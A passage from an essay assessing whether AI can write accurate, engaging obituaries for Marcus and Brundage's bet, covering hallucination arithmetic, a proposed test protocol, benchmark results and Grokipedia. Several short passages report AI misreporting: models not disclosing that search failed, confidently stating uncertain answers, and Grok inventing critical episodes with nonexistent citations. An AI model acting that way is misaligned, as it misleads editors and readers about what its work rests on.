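Researchers have tried to fix some of these problems. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also measures recall, the share of the facts in reference sources that a text includes, and gives important facts more weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) also takes importance into account when scoring. *PolitNuggets* (2026) scores biographies of political figures on how much of a reference biography they capture and how much of their text the reference supports. But in a separate fact-checking step, it instructs the AI judge to choose "likely_true" when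 the evidence is thin, even though thin evidence is a reason to cut a claim from an obituary.

### Why a high score can still fail

Readers get a whole obituary, not an average claim, so the clean rate, the share of texts with no unsupported claim, matters more than factual precision. If a text has *n* claims and each has an independent chance *e* of being wrong, then

clean rate = (1 − *e*)^*n*

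If each text makes 60 claims and 1% of claims are wrong, factual precision is 99%, but only about 55% of texts have no errors. If one in five errors is obvious, 0.2% of claims contain an obvious error, and about 89% of texts have no obvious errors.

Sixty claims is on the low side for a Times obituary. The texts that Min and colleagues examined had 225 to 270 claims per 1,000 words, so a typical obituary might contain about 240.

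| Claims that are wrong | Clean texts (60 claims) | No obvious error (60 claims) | Clean texts (240 claims) | No obvious error (240 claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 89% | 9% | 62% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 99% | 79% | 95% |

A system that is right 99% of the time would therefore make an obvious error in more than a third of full-length obituaries. At an error rate of 0.1%, a system would fail one time in five if every error counted, but only one time in twenty if just the obvious ones did.

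Real errors tend to cluster rather than occur independently. A system that has picked the wrong John Hemming, for example, will get his school, degree and career wrong together. Clustering leaves more texts free of errors at the same average error rate. In 100 texts of 60 claims each, a 1% rate means 60 errors. They would affect about 45 texts if scattered at random, but could affect at most ten if they came in groups of six. Those ten texts would be much worse, and their errors would be easier to spot. The Cronkite appraisal is an example of clustered errors by a human writer.

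Error rates also vary by subject. Min and colleagues found that models made more errors about people who appeared rarely in the training data. Suppose a system's error rate is 0.1% for famous people and 1.9% for obscure ones. With equal numbers of each and 60 claims per text, the average would still be 1%, but 94% of the texts about famous people would be free of errors, compared with only 32% of those about obscure people. A developer who chose the subjects could therefore get either result.

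### One good text is not enough

A reader of Marcus and Brundage's post objected that the bet's terms omit repeatability, so a single fluke could count, and called the bet "open to cherry picking". The objection is sound, because a system that wrote a clean obituary one time in ten would have an 88% chance of producing at least one clean obituary in 20 attempts, and its developer could show the judges that one.

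For the mathematics task, Marcus and Brundage adopted a suggestion to test the system on 20 papers and require success on all 20. They set no such number for obituaries. Applying the same rule to obituaries would prevent cherry-picking, but good systems would often fail. A system that succeeds on 95% of obituaries would get all 20 right only 36% of the time.

Even after 20 clean texts in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence, because a system that fails on 14% of texts would produce 20 clean ones in a row about one time in twenty. To bring that limit down to 5%, the judges would need 59 clean texts in a row. A larger test that tolerates a few failures is fairer to the system and gives the judges more information.

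### A proposed test

The following protocol is a proposal. The bet does not prescribe one, and the judges are free to use something simpler.

The judges choose 60 subjects after the developer has frozen the system, so that nobody can prepare for particular names. If a subject is alive, the text is a biography.

| Subjects | Number | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Famous people | 15 | Selecting from too much material |
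| Obscure people with a few reliable sources and no Wikipedia article | 15 | Not filling gaps |
| People who died in the past month | 15 | Finding facts that training did not supply |
| People with a namesake in a similar field | 15 | Keeping two lives apart |

The system writes one text of 800 to 1,200 words about each subject, with no second attempts or human edits. An experienced obituary writer has a day to write about the same person. Both receive the same notes from interviews with relatives and colleagues, and both may use the web, but published obituaries of the subject are blocked. Without warning, the judges also include five requests for obituaries of living people, which the system should decline. If it writes even one of these as if the person were dead, it fails, because obituary editors dread reporting a death that hasn't happened.

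Two fact-checkers split each text into claims and try to trace each claim to a source, without knowing which texts humans wrote. A third settles disagreements and uses the quick-search standard to decide whether each unsupported claim is obvious. At 240 claims per text, there are 28,800 claims, each checked twice, which would cost about $7,000 at the rates Min and colleagues paid in 2023. The actual cost might be several times higher because searching the open web takes longer than searching Wikipedia.

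To judge quality, a panel of obituary editors and a panel of general readers each choose the better text in every pair, again without knowing who wrote it. The editors first list the facts that each life story must include, so that a well-written text loses if it omits one, such as a prison term. The system needs to win at least 24 of the 60 pairs with each panel. A system exactly as good as the human writers would win at least that many about 95% of the time.

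To pass on accuracy, the system must write at least 57 of the 60 texts without an obvious hallucination. If the human writers fail more than three times under the same checks, the system may fail as many times as they do. With a limit of three failures, a system that avoids obvious errors in 98% of its texts would pass this part 97% of the time, and one that avoids them in 90% would pass 14% of the time.

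## How models have performed

Nobody appears to have run such a test yet, or published any other test on Marcus and Brundage's terms. The available evidence is narrower. Researchers and companies have counted errors in short biographies and chatbot answers, and several groups have compared an AI-written encyclopedia with Wikipedia. Some of the models could look facts up and others worked from memory, so their results are not comparable.

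### Biographies from memory

In 2023 Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's biographies had a factual precision of 58%, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026). At that rate, a biography with 60 claims would contain about 25 unsupported ones. Some of these would probably be true, because the checkers looked only in Wikipedia. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* switched its reference from the web to Wikipedia, precision fell by about 20 points for the training methods that produce long answers. If ChatGPT's score were 20 points higher, a biography with 60 claims would still contain more than a dozen errors.

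Newer models have not always hallucinated less. PersonQA is OpenAI's set of short questions about public figures, which models answer without looking anything up. In April 2025 OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions and the smaller o4-mini on 48%, compared with 16% for the older o1. OpenAI attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and so getting more right as well as more wrong.

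The same trade-off appeared in a much newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that the model declined closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5. It gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and its net score was slightly lower. Closed-book tests therefore measure willingness to guess as well as knowledge.

Anthropic's other reports from 2026 are mixed. In June, it said Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. In July, it reported a surprising number of cases in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. This is a problem for editors, who rely partly on a writer's hesitation to decide what to check.

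*MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) is closer to the bet's task. Martin Monperrus, a software researcher in Sweden, asked 33 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus", apparently without search, and marked the answers personally. Monperrus is not widely known and has no known namesakes, so the models were unlikely to make the common error of mixing up people who share a name.

Thirteen models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made no errors. Google's newer Gemini 3 Pro made four. It gave the wrong year for Monperrus's doctorate and the wrong subject for his dissertation, and it invented a research group and a postdoctoral job at McGill University. Grok 4 made nine errors, including several invented awards and an invented interest in photography. Most of these errors concern the kind of facts that an obituary states in its first few paragraphs.

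A model could avoid errors without writing a good biography. GPT-5 nano, a very small model, made no errors, but its answer was the shortest, at one eighth the length of the longest. Its answer contained the phrase "I don't have", as did those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which also made no errors. Admitting ignorance is the right behavior for a model without sources, but a newspaper could not print the result.

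Luck probably affected the results too, since Monperrus counted errors in one answer per model about one person. GPT-4o mini made no errors, while the larger GPT-4o made two. The marking was also imperfect, even though the marker knew every fact. The paper reports eight errors for GPT-4 in one place and seven in another.

### Answers with search

Search lowers the error rate considerably. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reports tests on the biography prompts from FActScore and on LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long factual answers. With search, GPT-5's reasoning version got about 1% of claims wrong on the biography prompts, less than a fifth of o3's rate. Without search, its error rate was a few times higher.

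OpenAI later reported results for answers to prompts that resemble ordinary ChatGPT conversations. The news site Aigazine gives the figures for the "Thinking" versions of three successive models. An AI grader with web access checked the answers, but it is unclear whether the models could also search the web. The last column below gives the error counts from Monperrus's test.

| Model | Claims that were wrong | Answers with a major error | Errors in Monperrus's biography |
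|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.1% | 7.3% | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.5% | 8.8% | 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0 |

All three measures got worse with GPT-5.1 and improved again with GPT-5.2. The change in the last column could easily be chance, but OpenAI's own figures are enough to show that a new version can perform worse than the previous one. Anyone building an obituary system would have to retest it after each change of model.

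The share of answers with a major error looks low partly because most chatbot answers are much shorter than an obituary. If 0.8% of the claims in a Times-length text of 240 claims were wrong, which is GPT-5.2's rate, and one error in five was obvious, about a third of the obituaries would contain an obvious error. Reducing that to one in twenty would require an eightfold cut in the share of wrong claims, to about 0.1%.

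OpenAI has improved its models since GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to produce hallucinations, so the results do not measure how often Astra errs in normal use. The test also has no separate score for biographies. The results suggest that factual accuracy is still improving, but they cannot show whether the rate has reached 0.1%.

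Another result in the same card may matter more for obituaries. OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally require search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often they failed to mention this in their final message. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol's failure rate was ten times Astra's. If a model doesn't report that its search failed, an editor will believe that an obituary written from memory is based on sources.

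These models are all from OpenAI. Monperrus's closed-book test comes closest to comparing models across companies, but it predates the models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released later in 2026.

### Can a second model catch the errors?

A checker that caught seven errors in eight would provide the eightfold reduction. Monperrus tested something similar by giving five models the biographies and a list of the false statements found in them, then asking which of the statements each biography contained. Gemini 3 Pro found 87.5%, or seven in eight, with almost no false alarms. Claude Opus 4.5 found 92%, but more than a quarter of its alarms were false.

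These checkers were given a list of known hallucinations. Monperrus points out that the method cannot detect a hallucination that is missing from the list, and nobody has such a list for a new obituary. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate checker even though it had made four errors in its own biography of Monperrus, which suggests that a model can recognize a listed error without knowing the facts.

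*Truth in Contrast* (2026) offers a more realistic comparison. GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, labeled claims in AI-written biographies as true or false, and two members of the research team with web access then checked a sample. On 109 English claims, the two people agreed with each other 88% of the time, but the model's labels matched theirs 76% of the time. The model's labels matched human labels more often in German (86%) and Hindi (83%), with 71 claims checked in each language.

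The sample is tiny, and some disagreements may concern vague claims rather than plain errors. Still, a checker that disagrees with humans on a quarter of claims would either miss many errors or cut a lot of true material. The result also casts some doubt on OpenAI's error rates near 1%, because an AI grader produced them. Those rates are more useful for comparing models scored by the same grader than for estimating how many mistakes an editor should expect.

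### Lives in Grokipedia

Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025, may be the largest experiment in writing biographies with AI. Musk said he had asked xAI to have its chatbot, Grok, review the top million Wikipedia articles, research the rest of the internet, correct mistakes and add context. Grokipedia had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation.

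Grokipedia is close to the bet's task in that Grok is supposed to work from online sources, but it often starts from a biography that Wikipedia's volunteers have already researched. Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study* (2026) describes a comparison of nearly 18,000 pairs of articles. Many Grokipedia versions closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial subset differed in style, sourcing and political leaning.

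Wording that appears in Grokipedia but not in Wikipedia is a better test of Grok's own work. PolitiFact found that this new material lacked support in the citations, had no references, or introduced misleading or opinionated claims. An accurate Grokipedia biography may therefore be accurate mostly because of Wikipedia's human editors.

The journalist Charlie Savage found this pattern in an article about himself. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)* (2026), he wrote that the basic facts were correct and appeared to come from Wikipedia, his own website and his New York Times page. But where Grok added criticism from a conservative viewpoint, it cited articles that do not exist and described episodes that never happened, he wrote in *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026). He thinks Grok invented such criticism because it had difficulty finding any.

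That suggests a risk for obituaries too. A Times obituary needs some assessment of the person and a telling anecdote or two, and the sources for an obscure subject may contain neither. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) tested an extreme version of the problem by having a language model write autobiography and comparing each scene with the documented record of the person's life. For 96.7% of the days the model wrote about, at least one scene had no support in the record. The result shows how often a model can invent material when the form calls for vivid detail that the record lacks, but the figure can't be used as an estimate for the bet because first-person memoir invites more invention than an obituary does.

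Because Savage was alive, he could object to the false material, and he got Grok to remove most of it with the help of a reader who proposed an experiment. Later in 2026, Lawfare reported that some requests for changes had been waiting more than six weeks, although Grokipedia had previously decided some within minutes.

Grokipedia also keeps changing. According to *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), all earlier studies examined version 0.1, which was much wordier than version 0.2. Those studies found that its citations were poorer than Wikipedia's, especially in political and controversial articles. They mostly compared sources, style and politics rather than counting false statements about people. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) suggests comparing articles about living and dead people as future work, because the literature about a person changes after death. Obituary writers work just as that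 change begins, when death notices and tributes are new and nobody has had time to correct them.

No newspaper or funeral company appears to have published a trial of AI obituaries, though examples of private use are easier to find. In Marketplace's *When ChatGPT writes your obituary* (2026), Donna Guthrie, who had recently turned 80, described asking ChatGPT to write her own obituary after her brother's death. She could check every line against her own memory, which few obituary editors can do.

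### The quality of the prose

There is even less evidence on whether the result would be engaging. Trained readers came to prefer a fine-tuned model's writing in blind comparisons, but those comparisons used literary excerpts, and nobody appears to have repeated them with obituaries.

The evidence about factual AI prose is less favorable. *AI-generated Grokipedia articles are longer, less readable, and cite fewer sources* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences, apparently the same one that Trinity College Dublin described. An encyclopedia has different aims from an obituary, but being long and hard to read would be a fault in either.

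The models Monperrus tested also wrote in formats that an obituary editor would reject. Gemini 3 Pro used 40 bullet points, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet divided the life into six sections with headings such as "Teaching and Mentorship", as a résumé would. GPT-5 mini and several others wrote essays. These are defaults, and Monperrus notes that getting a particular style or length takes additional prompting. A developer could fix the bullet points with one sentence of instructions, but it is much harder to specify how to choose the detail that makes a reader care about a stranger.

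More importantly, these studies do not measure accuracy and appeal on the same text. The two can conflict. GPT-5 nano avoided errors by giving a very short answer, while the AI memoirs were full of scenes, but almost none of the memoirs were free of errors. Good results for accuracy in one experiment and for style in another do not show that a single system can achieve both.

### What Marcus and Brundage have predicted since

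Shortly after making the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. He added that he "wouldn’t be shocked if none were reliably solved". He also predicted that hallucinations would remain a problem for generative AI.

Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, graded Marcus's forecast about the ten tasks as correct. Taylor wrote that AI could perhaps pass the reading comprehension task, but not any four of the tasks. Taylor did not assess the obituary task separately. The grade is little evidence about that task, because the forecast would still have been correct if a system had mastered obituaries and three other tasks in 2025.

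Brundage continued to make bold forecasts, including a 2025 prediction, quoted by Taylor, of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". Taylor judged that Brundage was likely wrong in a shorter-term forecast that AI capable of causing a very serious incident would probably arrive in 2025. Neither forecast mentions factual writing, so here they are evidence of little beyond Brundage's general confidence.

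In 2026, Marcus remained unconvinced that AI had reached human-level intelligence. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, which he wrote with Quattrociocchi and Capraro, disputes an essay in Nature that claimed it had. They do not discuss the bet, but they argue that developers increasingly train models on benchmarks or similar data, so that a model scores well on a test and then does worse in slightly different conditions. This concern applies to the obituary task too, and the judges could guard against it by choosing new subjects.

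The other argument is harder to answer. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. The final ratings often matched, but when the evidence was mixed or incomplete, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgment, while the models tended to give confident ratings. An obituary writer has similarly incomplete evidence when the only source for a charity is an unsigned tribute page. The study predates the models of 2026, and OpenAI's broken-search test suggests that newer models are better at reporting missing information, though it tests a much simpler kind of uncertainty.

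Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring no "robust solution" to hallucinations, and even a critic who rejected several of his other forecasts for that year accepted this one. But Marcus did not specify what error rate would count as robust, so people can read the same results in opposite ways. Monperrus concluded both that zero hallucinations is achievable, since thirteen models produced none, and that the leading companies have yet to solve the problem permanently, since GPT-5.1 made two errors after GPT-5 had made none.

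Published results do not show that models are robust, if "robust" means staying accurate across subjects and versions without anyone checking. The obituary task is less demanding, because the system may search, run a second model as a checker and cut whatever it cannot support. Marcus could therefore lose this item to a system that omits unsupported claims, even if he is right about language models in general.
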